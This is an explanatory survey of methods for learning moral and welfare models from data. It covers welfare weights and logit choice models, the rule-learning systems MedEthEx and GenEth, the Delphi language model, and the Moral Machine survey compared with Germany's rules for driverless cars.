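# Learning moral and welfare models from data and testing them against policy priorities

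## What it means to learn a moral model from data

A moral model is a rule, a set of weights or a formula that ranks actions, people or outcomes as better or worse. Philosophers usually argue for such rankings from principles. Some economists, psychologists and computer scientists instead estimate them from records of what people judged, chose or decided, such as survey answers about which of two patients should get a kidney, or a government's list of households ranked by who will receive benefit payments first. A researcher can then check whether a real policy prioritizes the same people as the estimated model.

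Researchers learn moral models from data partly because ethical theories are hard to program. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) describe a "top-down" approach, in which a programmer picks a theory and a computer applies it to the facts. They object that ethicists support many rival theories and that these theories are too vague to implement. A "bottom-up" system learns to predict human judgements about concrete cases, so nobody has to choose a theory first. However, its predictions may rely on surface features that match people's judgements only in the training cases.

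### What goes in and what comes out

Researchers feed these models with several sorts of data:

- Case judgements, meaning a person's verdict on one described situation. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) introduced Delphi, a language model that learned from short descriptions of situations, each with a human verdict attached.
- Choices between two options. Freedman and colleagues showed 289 people all 28 possible pairs of eight fictional patients, who differed in age, drinking and general health, and asked each time who should receive the one available kidney. In the experiment of *From Weights to Words* (2026), 450 people compared actions in everyday dilemmas and picked the one that was "more ethical or understandable".
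- Measured outcomes such as health, consumption or life satisfaction, from which an analyst can work out how much each person gains.
- Allocations, meaning real decisions about who gets something scarce. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, start from the order in which PROGRESA, a Mexican programme of cash transfers, ranked poor households.

A moral model learned from data may be a rule, such as a chain of yes-or-no questions that ends in a verdict; a set of weights, one for each feature that affects the decision; or a full welfare function, which the next part defines. The same data can support more than one of these. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) uses people's choices between kidney patients to compare a new kind of model with decision trees (the chains of questions) and logistic models (the weights).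 It fits each person separately because moral judgements differ so much between people.

A finished model can describe the priorities implied by a decision-maker's choices, or it can guide future decisions. Björkegren and colleagues propose using their method both to audit existing programmes and to check proposed ones before they start. VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), their plain-language account, gives the example of a local charity that audits a planned vaccine allocation and brings the results to a public hearing. Freedman and colleagues used their model to guide decisions, though only in simulation. They put their estimated weights into the algorithm of a kidney exchange, where patients with a willing but incompatible donor swap donors, and used the weights to break ties between solutions that gave the same number of transplants.

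### Welfare functions and their weights

A welfare function is a formula that turns the benefits to each person into one number, by which an analyst can rank policies. In its most common form it is a weighted sum:

S = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + w₃g₃ + …

Here g₁ is the first person's gain from the policy and w₁ is their welfare weight, which is how much a unit of benefit to them counts relative to the same benefit to somebody else. If a government gives a poor household a weight of 2 and a rich one a weight of 1, it values one unit of benefit to the poor household as much as two units to the rich one.

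The gain itself often has several parts, and they need weights too. A cash transfer might cut a child's sick days and also raise what the family can spend. An impact weight fixes how much one kind of outcome, such as health, counts relative to another, such as consumption, so that a household's gain becomes

g = b_health × (gain in health) + b_consumption × (gain in consumption).

Björkegren and colleagues add a constant to this sum to capture any value, under the policy, of giving someone the benefit regardless of its measured effects. A ranking on its own can be hard to interpret because welfare weights, which apply to people, are multiplied by impact weights, which apply to outcomes.

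In *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) point out that leaving out welfare weights is still a value judgement, because a plain average is a welfare function in which every weight equals 1. In ordinary machine learning, they argue, a programmer who trains a classifier to maximize accuracy has in effect assumed that a correct prediction is worth the same to everyone it concerns.

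### Two households and three senses of priority

Suppose an official can help only one of two households today. Household A would gain 4 units of welfare and household B would gain 10. She helps A. If she always picks the larger weighted gain, then 4w_A is greater than 10w_B, where w_A and w_B are the households' welfare weights, so A's weight must be more than 2.5 times B's.

Suppose the gains are swapped, so that A would gain 10 and B only 4, and the official still serves A first. Then 10w_A is greater than 4w_B, which shows only that A's weight is more than 0.4 times B's. The weights could be 3 for A and 1 for B, or equal, or even 1 for A and 2 for B, in which case she serves second the household she weights more heavily. Björkegren and colleagues make the same point about a programme that ranks the poor first. The ranking may reflect heavier weights on the poor, but if the poor gain more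 from the programme, it also fits equal weights, and if they gain much more, it fits even heavier weights on the rich than on the poor.

Impact weights can also lead an official to serve A first. In the first case, A gains 4 units and B gains 10. If A's gain is 3 units of health and 1 of consumption, and B's is 1 of health and 9 of consumption, an official who values a unit of health at more than four units of consumption will serve A first even if she gives A and B equal welfare weights. She does so because A gains more health.

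The word "priority" can refer to three different things that are often confused. Stated priorities are what should come first according to a policy's documents, officials or constituents, such as "the poorest households". The decision rule is who the policy actually ranks first, whatever the reason, and here it ranks A before B. Implied priorities are the welfare and impact weights that would make the decision rule the best choice, given what each household gains. In the first case, where the gains are already summed to 4 for A and 10 for B, they include a weight on A more than 2.5 times the weight on B.

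A critic who concludes that the government favours a group because it is at the top of a list is inferring priorities from the decision rule alone and ignoring how much the group gains. Equal treatment can also mislead. As VoxDev notes, a policy that looks neutral may hide a strong preference if one of the groups it ranks equally benefits much less. For example, if A would gain 4 and B would gain 10, an official who tosses a coin to choose between them is treating A's welfare as worth two and a half times B's.

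Implied priorities depend on the real gains, and the official may have been wrong about those. If she believed that A would gain 12, she could have served A first while caring about both households equally. The implied weight of more than 2.5 would then correctly describe what her decision amounted to, but it would be a poor guide to her motives. Sometimes the allocation was negotiated, so no single official's motives lie behind it. Björkegren and colleagues accept this, and suggest that a policymaker who dislikes the weights implied by her policy can change the policy.

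Economists also distinguish between stated preferences, which people give in answer to questions, and revealed preferences, which are inferred from what people chose. Survey experiments on moral choice have features of both. Freedman's participants each made 28 choices about who should get a kidney, but the patients were fictional. Economists generally class hypothetical choices like these as stated preferences, as Björkegren and colleagues do with the allocation questions they put to Mexican residents. The same statistical methods apply to both kinds of data, but the evidence differs. Researchers can use surveys to ask about trade-offs that no government has yet faced, while a real allocation shows what happened when money and other people's objections were involved.

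### The basic choice model

So far the official has been perfectly consistent. Real records are not. An office will serve A before B in one month and B before A in the next with the same gains at stake, and no set of fixed weights can account for both decisions if the larger weighted gain must always win. Analysts therefore use a choice model, in which the option with the higher estimated value wins more often, but not always. The standard version gives the probability of choosing A over B as

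P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(S_A − S_B)))

where S_A is the weighted gain from serving A and S_B the weighted gain from serving B. When the two are equal the probability is one half. A lead of 1 for A raises it to 73 per cent and a lead of 2 to 88 per cent; at a lead of 6, B comes first about once in 400 times.

The randomness in the formula mostly reflects what the researcher doesn't know. In the standard textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation*, Train assumes that all the factors behind a choice would together determine it with certainty, and that the researcher can give only a probability because she observes only some of them. For Björkegren and colleagues, the random term may also cover errors in measuring welfare or mistakes in the allocation. It can also reflect unstable preferences. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) draws on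 psychological studies in which people form their preferences as they go, so their first few choices in an unfamiliar setting may not match their later ones. When researchers pool many respondents, the term also includes disagreement between them. A split of 63 to 37 might come from a hundred people who each waver, or from 63 who are sure of one answer and 37 who are equally sure of the other. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) criticises Freedman's study for estimating one set of scores from answers that varied greatly.

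To fit the model, a computer searches for the weights that make the observed choices as probable as possible, a procedure called maximum likelihood. An invented case shows what the search has to work with. An office has faced 200 pairs of households, one of type A and one of type B in each. In 100 of the pairs A stood to gain 4 and B 10, and the office served A first 73 times. In the other 100 A stood to gain only 3, and went first 15 times. Under the formula, a share of 73 per cent corresponds to a lead of about 1.0 for A, and a share of 15 per cent to a lead of about −1.7. So

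4w_A − 10w_B ≈ 1.0
3w_A − 10w_B ≈ −1.7

Subtracting one equation from the other gives a w_A of about 2.7 and a w_B of about 1.0, so type A counts for roughly 2.75 times as much as type B. The first hundred pairs alone could not have determined these weights, because infinitely many combinations satisfy the first equation. The ratio can be estimated only because the gains varied and the office's choices changed in response.

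Real data seldom fit the model exactly. Freedman and colleagues illustrate this with three patients and 100 respondents for each pair: 63 pick a over b, 72 pick a over c, and 58 pick b over c. They use the Bradley–Terry model, which is the formula above in another notation. Each patient has a score p, equal to exp(S), and respondents pick a over b with probability p_a / (p_a + p_b). With a's score set at 1.00, the best fit gives b 0.57 and c 0.40, which predict shares of 64, 71 and 59 per cent. The fit is inexact because two free scores must match three percentages.

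Only the ratios between such scores are meaningful, because doubling all the scores changes no prediction. As Train writes, utility "has no natural level or scale". The ratios do not measure moral importance, however. In the real survey, the most favoured patient scored 1.00 and the next 0.24. This means that respondents very rarely passed over the first patient, and Freedman and colleagues warn that it does not make saving that patient more than four times as important. The households' weights could support a stronger interpretation because the gains were in units of welfare, whereas the kidney survey never measured what each patient stood to gain.

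A good fit is also weak evidence of how people reached their decisions. The economist Daniel McFadden, a founder of this branch of statistics, cautioned in *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976) that researchers can use or "misuse" the logit formula without a theory of choice. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) similarly caution in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* that better prediction on large datasets of moral choices does not always bring a better understanding of the behaviour.

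### Describing and justifying

Accurately predicting people's moral decisions doesn't show that any of those decisions were right. The literature interprets models both as predicting what people decide and as showing what is right, sometimes for the same model, and Delphi is the clearest case. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* places Delphi within descriptive ethics, which states facts about what people believe. For example, "people think abandoning babies is bad" is a descriptive claim, while "abandoning babies is bad" is prescriptive. The paper grants that the two kinds of claim are related, since people tend to disapprove of acts they think most others avoid, but it presents Delphi only as a descriptive model.

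Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, reject the defence. They argue that a system that returns a verdict on a new situation is prescribing, whatever its makers intended. Even a model that fits well could offer little more than a poll of the people who supplied the data. They add that conflicting judgements are expected and worth recording in a description of a population, but make a guide to action contradict itself.

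The objection is strong against Delphi because users received only a verdict ("It's bad", "you shouldn't"), with no mention of whose opinion it was. It is weaker when the result is stated as a fact about what particular people think. For example, a reader can accept that "most of these respondents would give the kidney to the younger of two otherwise identical patients" and still think the respondents are wrong.

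Welfare weights can be read in the same two ways. Rosenfeld and Xu describe w as something a social planner chooses, for example to help people on low incomes. Björkegren and colleagues use nearly the same formula but estimate w from a past allocation. The planner has to justify her weights, while the estimate only has to be accurate. Basing a recommendation on the estimate requires a further premise, for example that the people whose decisions produced the data had the standing to decide and knew enough to decide well. Anyone arguing over whether a model or a policy should change when the two conflict has to examine that premise.

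Freedman and colleagues left race out of their patient profiles because most of the people they asked did not consider it an acceptable ground for priority. This was already a decision about which judgements to admit. They do not advocate using their weights in a real exchange. Their respondents were online workers who may not represent the public and who had no expert advice on matters such as the outlook for a patient with skin cancer in remission. They think a working system would need input from patients, donors, surgeons and hospital staff.

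## Learning rules and verdicts from labelled cases

Researchers use labelled cases, which are described situations with verdicts attached, in two main ways. Some run a program that searches for if-then rules that reproduce the verdicts. Others train a language model on a very large number of verdicts. The trained model returns a verdict on any sentence a user types, but it doesn't produce a rule.

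### How a program finds a rule

Inductive logic programming is a kind of machine learning that produces logical rules. The user supplies positive examples, for which some conclusion is true, and negative examples, for which it is false. The user can also supply background knowledge, meaning facts and rules that the program takes as given. The program then looks for a rule that covers all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. In outline, the search goes like this:

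1. The user describes each case by a list of features, such as how much harm an action would prevent.
2. The program starts with a candidate rule, often one so general that it covers every case.
3. If the rule covers a negative example, the program specialises it by adding a condition or tightening an old one.
4. If the rule then misses a positive example, the program generalises it by loosening a condition or by adding an alternative, joined to the rest by "or".
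5. The search stops when the rule fits all the examples. If a new case arrives that the rule gets wrong, the program revises it.

In *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020) recommend the method for ethics, where examples are scarce, because it can learn from only a few and because people can read and correct the resulting rules.

### MedEthEx and the patient who refuses treatment

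In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) applied inductive logic programming to a medical dilemma. They had begun with a top-down program, JEREMY, which computes the utilitarian answer. Its user rates how pleasant or unpleasant each action would be for each person, from 2 down to −2, and how likely that effect is (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). JEREMY multiplies the two numbers and adds up the results for each action. They thought the arithmetic worked but rejected utilitarianism, since the highest total can come from killing one person to save five.

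They turned instead to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several prima facie duties, obligations that hold unless a stronger one overrides them. Ross relied on intuition to decide which duty is stronger in a given case. The team wanted to learn a procedure for deciding this from cases on which ethicists agree.

Their program, MedEthEx, covers a single kind of dilemma. A healthcare worker has recommended a treatment, a competent adult patient has refused it, and she must either try again to change his mind or accept his decision as final. The choice involves three duties: avoiding harm (nonmaleficence), doing good (beneficence) and respecting the patient's autonomy. Each action gets a score on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. Trying again always scores −1 on autonomy. Accepting scores +2 if the worker believes the refusal is fully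 autonomous and +1 if she doesn't. A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands his situation and is free of outside pressure and of things like pain or irrational fear.

The team trained the program on four invented cases:

- A patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs. The worker should accept.
- A patient with a passing virus refuses a drug that would only ease some symptoms, because he has heard false rumours that it is unsafe. The worker should accept.
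- A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, having convinced himself that he has no cancer. The worker should try again.
- A patient refuses safe, simple surgery to remove a large facial growth that has damaged his career and social life. His doctor thinks that he refuses out of depression, and should try again.

The verdicts came from the project's own ethicist and from a book on medical decisions by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. For each duty, the program subtracts the other action's score from the better action's score. In the antibiotic case, accepting scores −2, −2 and +2 on the three duties and trying again scores +2, +2 and −1, so the differences are −4, −4 and +3.

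| Case | Better action | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| Virus | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Chemotherapy | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Facial growth | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

Each row is a positive example. Swapping the two actions reverses all the signs and gives a negative example, so four cases provide eight examples. The program looks for a rule made up of one or more clauses, each a set of minimum differences. One action is better than another if its differences reach all the minimums in at least one clause.

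Suppose the cases are added one at a time, and each minimum rises only as far as the latest case requires. Every minimum starts at −4, the lowest possible value, so the rule covers everything. The antibiotic case adds a negative example with +4, +4 and −3, and a minimum of −2 on autonomy is enough to exclude it. The reversed virus case, with 0, +2 and −2, would still pass, so the minimum on autonomy rises to −1. The rule now amounts to "always accept".

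The chemotherapy case does not fit this rule. Accepting that refusal has differences of −2, −2 and +2, which pass the minimum on autonomy, although the verdict was to try again. Adding a minimum of −1 on avoiding harm excludes this case, but it also excludes the antibiotic case, where accepting the refusal risks the patient's life. The antibiotic case therefore needs its own clause, with a minimum of +3 on autonomy, which only a fully autonomous refusal can reach. The chemotherapy case needs another clause, under which trying again is better when it prevents some harm and scores no more than 2 lower on autonomy.

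Finally, the case of the facial growth involves no harm, so the rule as it stands would have the doctor accept. The clause that covers the virus case gains a minimum of −3 on doing good, and the facial growth gets its own clause. The result is the rule that Anderson and colleagues published. One action is better than the other if

- autonomy is at least +3; or
- avoiding harm is at least −1, doing good at least −3 and autonomy at least −1; or
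- avoiding harm is at least +1 and autonomy at least −2; or
- doing good is at least +3 and autonomy at least −2.

Under the learned rule, the worker should challenge a refusal if the refusal isn't fully autonomous and would either lead to some harm or give up a large benefit. Three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy make 18 possible cases, and the rule learned from four of them also gave the right action in the other 14. This is a modest success because the team chose both the scores and the training cases, and those cases are close to the boundary between refusals the worker should challenge and those the worker shouldn't.

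A weighted sum of the kind used in welfare functions could not have reproduced these verdicts. If the duties have weights h for avoiding harm, g for doing good and a for autonomy, the antibiotic case requires 3a > 4h + 4g, so h + g must be less than 0.75a. The chemotherapy case requires h + g > a. No positive weight on autonomy satisfies both. Anderson and colleagues chose inductive logic programming partly for this reason, although Dyoub and colleagues later described MedEthEx as computing a weighted sum.

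However, the scoring scale causes part of the problem. Accepting a fully autonomous refusal scores only one point more than accepting a partly autonomous one, yet the ethicists treat a fully autonomous refusal as decisive whatever the harm. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored 10 instead of 2, weights of 1.2 for avoiding harm, 0.8 for doing good and 1 for autonomy would reproduce the rule's answer in all 18 cases.

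### GenEth and the test against ethicists

Suppose a fifth patient refuses a drug that would prevent some harm and improve her life a little. She has misread the leaflet, so her refusal isn't fully autonomous. Her doctor has already explained the mistake twice, and she has asked him, in some distress, to stop. An ethicist says he should accept her refusal. This case has the same three scores as the chemotherapy case but the opposite verdict, so no set of minimums can fit both.

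GenEth (Anderson and Anderson, 2014), the successor to MedEthEx, uses such contradictions to find missing features. It starts with no features. An ethicist enters a case, names what matters in it and picks the better action. When two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the program flags the conflict. If the ethicist stands by both verdicts, she has to name a feature that only one case has or use a finer scale for an existing one. For the fifth patient, she might add a duty to avoid causing distress.

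One demonstration used six cases to learn a five-clause rule for whether an automated system should take control of a car from its driver. Under one clause, an action is better if it does more to keep the car in its lane, and under another it is better if it does more to prevent imminent harm to people. Anderson and Anderson warn that so few cases can't cover everything a driving system would meet, and the printed rule fails when, for example, a driver swerves out of her lane to avoid a pedestrian. Taking control is better under the lane clause because it would bring the car back into its lane, but leaving her in control is better under the harm clause because it protects the pedestrian. Since either clause is enough on its own, the rule makes each action better than the other. Anyone can find this fault by reading the rule, and an ethicist could repair it by adding the swerve as a seventh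 case.

To test GenEth, Anderson and Anderson put 28 multiple-choice questions to five ethicists. The questions covered reminders to take medication, refusals of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Of the 140 answers, 123 (88 per cent) matched the program's. A majority of the ethicists gave the program's answer on every question, and all five did on 17 questions.

These figures make the method look better than it is, because about 60 per cent of the questions were cases on which GenEth had been trained, and one of the five ethicists, who agreed with it every time, was a member of the project. Without her, the agreement is 95 answers out of 112, or 85 per cent, still mostly on training cases. The ethicists disagreed most about refusals of treatment, the dilemma for which MedEthEx was built. Anderson and Anderson expect better results if they reword the questions to make the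 relevant features clearer. That might raise agreement, but it would also make some of the ethicists' judgements for them, since a large part of the judgement is deciding which features of a messy situation matter.

### Rules for customer service

A system can also learn rules case by case while it is in use. In *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019) tried this for customer service, where company codes of ethics require honesty or confidentiality but seldom explain what this means for a particular reply. A trainer enters a customer's question and a sales reply, states some facts about the reply, and labels the reply as unethical or not.

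The first reply advertises a product as a healthy way to lose weight, without evidence, and the trainer labels it unethical. The program forms the most general rule, that any answer is unethical. The second reply has supporting evidence and the trainer accepts it, so the program narrows the rule to answers without supporting evidence. The third reply tells the customer that she will get fat without the product. It plays on her emotions and spreads a false belief, and the trainer labels it unethical. The program stores a general description of the case but does not change the rule. The fourth reply plays on emotions without spreading a false belief, and the trainer accepts it. The program then expands the rule, so that an answer is unethical if it lacks evidence or spreads a false belief. Because the program keeps short descriptions of the unethical replies it has seen, it can revise the rule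 without starting again.

The learned rule can contain only conditions that somebody has allowed in advance, in a list of "mode declarations". Here the list held three: lacking supporting evidence, spreading a false belief, and exploiting emotions. If a reply gave away another customer's address, a trainer could label it unethical, but the program couldn't form a rule about privacy, however many such cases it received.

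*A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues* (Dyoub, Letteri and colleagues, 2021) describes a later prototype built to monitor customer-service chats. When no rule yields a verdict, a human expert labels the case, and the program learns a rule and applies it. People still have to write the mode declarations by hand. The team had tested the prototype only on "a very small set of examples" and had no agreed standard for measuring its moral performance, so it demonstrates a mechanism but provides little evidence of how good the learned rules would be.

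### Delphi

A text model needs no list of features because it takes the situation as ordinary language. Delphi's developers started from T5-11B, a general language model from Google with 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Some of the developers had already helped to train a version of it, called UNICORN, to answer common-sense questions. The Delphi team then trained UNICORN on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million human judgements. Common sense was a useful starting point because a model needs some information about electricity to classify letting a child touch a socket with a coin as wrong.

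In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) took these judgements from four existing datasets and converted them into a common question-and-answer format. About 1.5 million come from Social Chemistry, which deals with everyday situations. The other datasets contribute short moral stories, social media posts that workers had marked for bias, and situations chosen because the right answer was clear. Most of the people who supplied the judgements were educated, white crowdworkers (people paid online for small tasks) in the United States.

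Delphi's answers can change with small additions to a description. It classifies killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. Someone would have to score the bear, the child and the motive before MedEthEx could give such an answer.

Delphi gave the same verdict as the crowdworkers on 92.8 per cent of the judgements that the team held back from training. Both the 2022 revision of *Can Machines Learn Morality?* and the 2025 journal article report this figure. The preprint compared Delphi with GPT-3, a general model from OpenAI, which scored 60.2 per cent. The article adds GPT-4, a model from 2023, which scored 79.5 per cent. The article also describes Delphi more narrowly, as a system that predicts the moral judgements of participants in the United States, whereas the preprint referred to teaching machines moral sense.

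Delphi outscored the general models partly because it had trained on judgements from the same datasets as the test questions, which shared the same labelling habits. When Jiang and colleagues gave GPT-3 some worked examples with each question, its score rose from 60.2 to 82.8 per cent, higher than GPT-4 scored without examples. Delphi reached 86.9 per cent with only a thousandth of its training data. The researchers also found that the kind of training example mattered more than the number. Training on a mixture of simple descriptions ("speaking") and more complex ones ("speaking loudly in a library") gave 89.7 per cent, against 87.1 per cent for a set seven times as large that contained only simple descriptions.

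The test measures how well Delphi predicts the verdicts of similar crowdworkers on similar situations. Members of the public tried it on many other situations, and had sent it over four million queries by the 2022 revision. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* shows how erratic the answers could be. Delphi rated spending 15 dollars on Christmas presents for one's children as reasonable, rated 15,000 or even 15 million dollars as okay, and called the spending wasteful only at 15 billion. Users also drew racist and sexist verdicts from it, and within days the developers added a disclaimer to the website. The team conceded that Delphi did badly on acts that might be unlawful. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* gives the team's example that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light.

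### Giving Delphi a morality questionnaire

Since Delphi has no written rule, researchers can only infer its priorities from its answers. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, did this by giving it questionnaires that psychologists use on people. They expected its answers to resemble the views of young, English-speaking North Americans because they believed most of the annotators came from that group.

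The researchers had to adapt the questionnaires because people rate statements on a six- or seven-point scale, while Delphi's output falls into three classes: good, bad or neutral. For one questionnaire, they turned each statement into ten differently worded prompts and counted how many answers supported it. In one part of another, Delphi agreed with every statement, including those that conservatives and liberals usually rate differently, and disagreed with almost every direct negation. The researchers therefore added milder opposites, such as "Sometimes I am not proud of my country's history", and measured how consistently Delphi rejected them.

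The results broadly matched their expectation:

- Of three broad kinds of moral concern, Delphi's answers gave most importance to autonomy (personal rights and freedoms), then to divinity (purity and religious order), and least to community. Studies of people find that Americans, and young ones in particular, also rely mainly on autonomy.
- Of five moral "foundations", care and fairness came out highest and loyalty to one's group lowest. People who call themselves liberal also tend to put care and fairness first.
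- On a scale of utilitarian thinking, Delphi agreed with every item holding that everyone's welfare counts equally, and with none holding that harming someone can be right for the greater good.

The last result is more informative than the trolley-style examples that Delphi's developers used. Those examples showed that Delphi rates running over one person to save four as more acceptable than running over four to save one. Fraser and colleagues point out that a utilitarian and someone who believes in absolute rules would both accept that ranking. They would disagree about whether running over the one person is acceptable at all.

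It is uncertain how far the annotators explain these patterns. Nobody gave them the questionnaires. For some of the datasets, Fraser and colleagues knew only that the annotators were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. So they relied on surveys of such workers in general, who are on average younger, better educated and poorer than the US population, and more likely to be Democrats. The evidence is that Delphi's answers resemble the known views of people like the annotators. Some of the same pattern could have come from the general text T5 was trained on. A better test would be to retrain the model on the verdicts of a different group and see whether its answers changed.

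### Written principles from public judgements

The Andersons' programs produce principles from the judgements of ethicists. *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion* (Awad, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) proposes doing the same with the public's judgements. Researchers would write vignettes in which values conflict, ask people what should happen, and use machine learning to extract principles from the answers. The principles would summarise the policy implied by the public's choices, and could also serve as rules for autonomous systems.

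The public is harder to learn from than a panel of ethicists who agree. If 60 people out of 100 would accept a patient's refusal and 40 would not, a program that tolerates no contradictions receives the same case as both a positive and a negative example. Keeping only the majority's verdict removes the contradiction, but the resulting principle looks equally firm whether 51 people supported it or 99. Anderson and Anderson suggest attaching a probability to each clause, perhaps based on the size of the majority behind it. This would bring rule learning closer to the choice models that other researchers use to estimate moral weights from surveys.

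Anyone can compare a written principle with a policy clause by clause and find exactly where they differ. Suppose a hospital tells its staff to accept every refusal by a competent adult. The MedEthEx rule, learned from ethicists' judgments, gives a different answer in 7 of the 18 possible cases. In all seven, the refusal isn't fully autonomous. In six of them it would lead to some harm, and in the seventh the patient would lose a large benefit but no harm is at stake.

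But the comparison can't go beyond the three duties. MedEthEx draws on a theory of medical ethics that includes justice, but leaves justice out because the dilemma concerns one patient at a time. If the treatment would take the last bed on a ward, the rule can't account for the person who would otherwise get it. Most questions about a policy's priorities involve trade-offs like this between people.

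A user can ask Delphi about the last bed by typing in the case. But to learn which priorities lie behind the answer, a researcher would have to write many versions of the case, changing one detail at a time, and record when the verdict changes. The answers about Christmas presents suggest that the pattern could be hard to interpret. Even a perfectly regular pattern would consist of verdicts such as "it's okay" or "it's wrong", which don't show how much benefit to one patient would outweigh a given loss to another.

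## Estimating moral weights from many people's choices

To find out how much of one thing people would give up for another, researchers ask them to choose between two outcomes and vary the details from question to question. With enough choices, researchers can estimate how strongly each detail affects the decisions of one person or a whole population.

### Isolating one attribute

Social scientists call this design conjoint analysis. Each option combines several attributes, such as a patient's age and health. A computer sets the attributes at random, or works through every combination, so that no attribute tends to come with another. If the young patients in a survey were mostly healthy and the old ones mostly ill, researchers couldn't tell whether respondents favoured youth or health.

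The usual summary is the average marginal component effect. It is the difference that one attribute makes to an option's chance of being chosen, averaged over everything else that varies:

effect of youth = P(chosen, given young) − P(chosen, given old)

In the kidney survey by Freedman and colleagues, each of the eight fictional patients was 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily, and either had skin cancer in remission or had no other health problems. Respondents chose the four 70-year-olds in 56.1, 36.3, 23.6 and 6.4 per cent of the comparisons in which they appeared, an average of 30.6. Each comparison required choosing one of two patients, so the average over all eight must be 50 per cent, and the 30-year-olds must have averaged 69.4. Being 30 rather than 70 therefore raised a patient's chance of being chosen by about 39 percentage points. The same arithmetic gives about 32 points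 for drinking rarely and a little over 18 for never having had cancer.

The measured effect of an attribute depends on what else varies in the survey. If one patient in every pair stood to gain nothing from a transplant, nearly everyone would choose the other, and the measured effect of age would shrink even though people cared about age as much as before. Researchers who want to predict choices in new cases therefore usually fit a choice model, which gives each attribute a weight.

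### The Moral Machine

In the largest survey of this kind, people decided whom a driverless car should kill. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes a website, launched in June 2016, that showed visitors a car whose brakes had failed. The car would kill one group of one to five characters if it stayed on course and another if it swerved. The 20 possible characters included a baby in a stroller, an elderly man, a pregnant woman, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred.

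Each session had 13 dilemmas. One was entirely random, and the other 12 tested six contrasts, with two dilemmas for each: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, young or old, women or men, fit or unfit, and high or low social status. The program also randomised which group would die if the car did nothing, whether the potential victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. It chose from about 26 million possible dilemmas, so hardly anybody saw the same one twice.

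By the end of 2017, about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories had made 39.6 million decisions. The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The effect of age was 49 percentage points, so respondents spared the younger group in about three out of four choices between young and old. A pooled share like this does not show how many people care about age.

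On average, men and women, rich and poor, and religious and non-religious respondents all leaned the same way on every attribute. Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters, based on how similar their answers were. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in a cluster that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in one made up largely of Latin American countries.

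The respondents chose themselves by visiting the site. Of the roughly 586,000 who gave their details, only 27 per cent were women, and most users had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. The researchers reweighted the American answers to match the US population on age, gender, income and education, and the direction and order of almost all the effects stayed the same. This is somewhat reassuring, but reweighting cannot correct for unmeasured traits, such as an interest in driverless cars. Nor can the enormous sample, which only makes the estimates very precise for the kind of person who visits such a site. Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the estimates as conclusive evidence of what a society wants.

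The dilemmas were also simpler than real accidents. Every character's age and occupation was certain, and so was every death.

### The German rules

In 2017 the German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving proposed ethical rules for driverless cars, which Awad and colleagues describe as the only official guidance of its kind at the time. They compared the rules with their three strongest preferences and found one agreement, one open question and one conflict:

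- In Rule 7, the commission gives human life priority over animal life in a dilemma. Respondents strongly agreed.
- In Rule 9, it leaves open whether a manufacturer may program a car to sacrifice a few people to save many. Respondents strongly favoured doing so.
- Also in Rule 9, it prohibits any distinction between victims by personal features such as age. Respondents made exactly this distinction, and the four characters they spared most often were the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman.

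Awad and colleagues think policymakers who give children no special status will have to explain why, and will face a backlash the first time a car sacrifices children in a dilemma. They do not conclude that the commission should change its rule.

But the commission was writing a general rule for machines, while each respondent was choosing which of two groups on a screen to save. Someone might choose to save a child and still object to a car that uses age to decide whom to save.

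### When equal treatment is an option

Visitors to the Moral Machine could not answer that the car should ignore people's ages. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that this forced choice produced much of the apparent preference for treating people unequally. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain about one attribute at a time. About half, picked at random, had to say which group the car should save, while the others could also answer that it should treat both groups equally.

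When participants had to choose whom to save, their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's. For example, 87.7 per cent chose to save women rather than men. When they could choose equal treatment, 97.9 per cent wanted it for men and women, and about 80 per cent for children and the elderly. In another of their studies, 89.9 per cent of 993 Americans preferred a car that considered only the situation, such as how many people were at risk, to one that also considered personal features such as age, gender and status.

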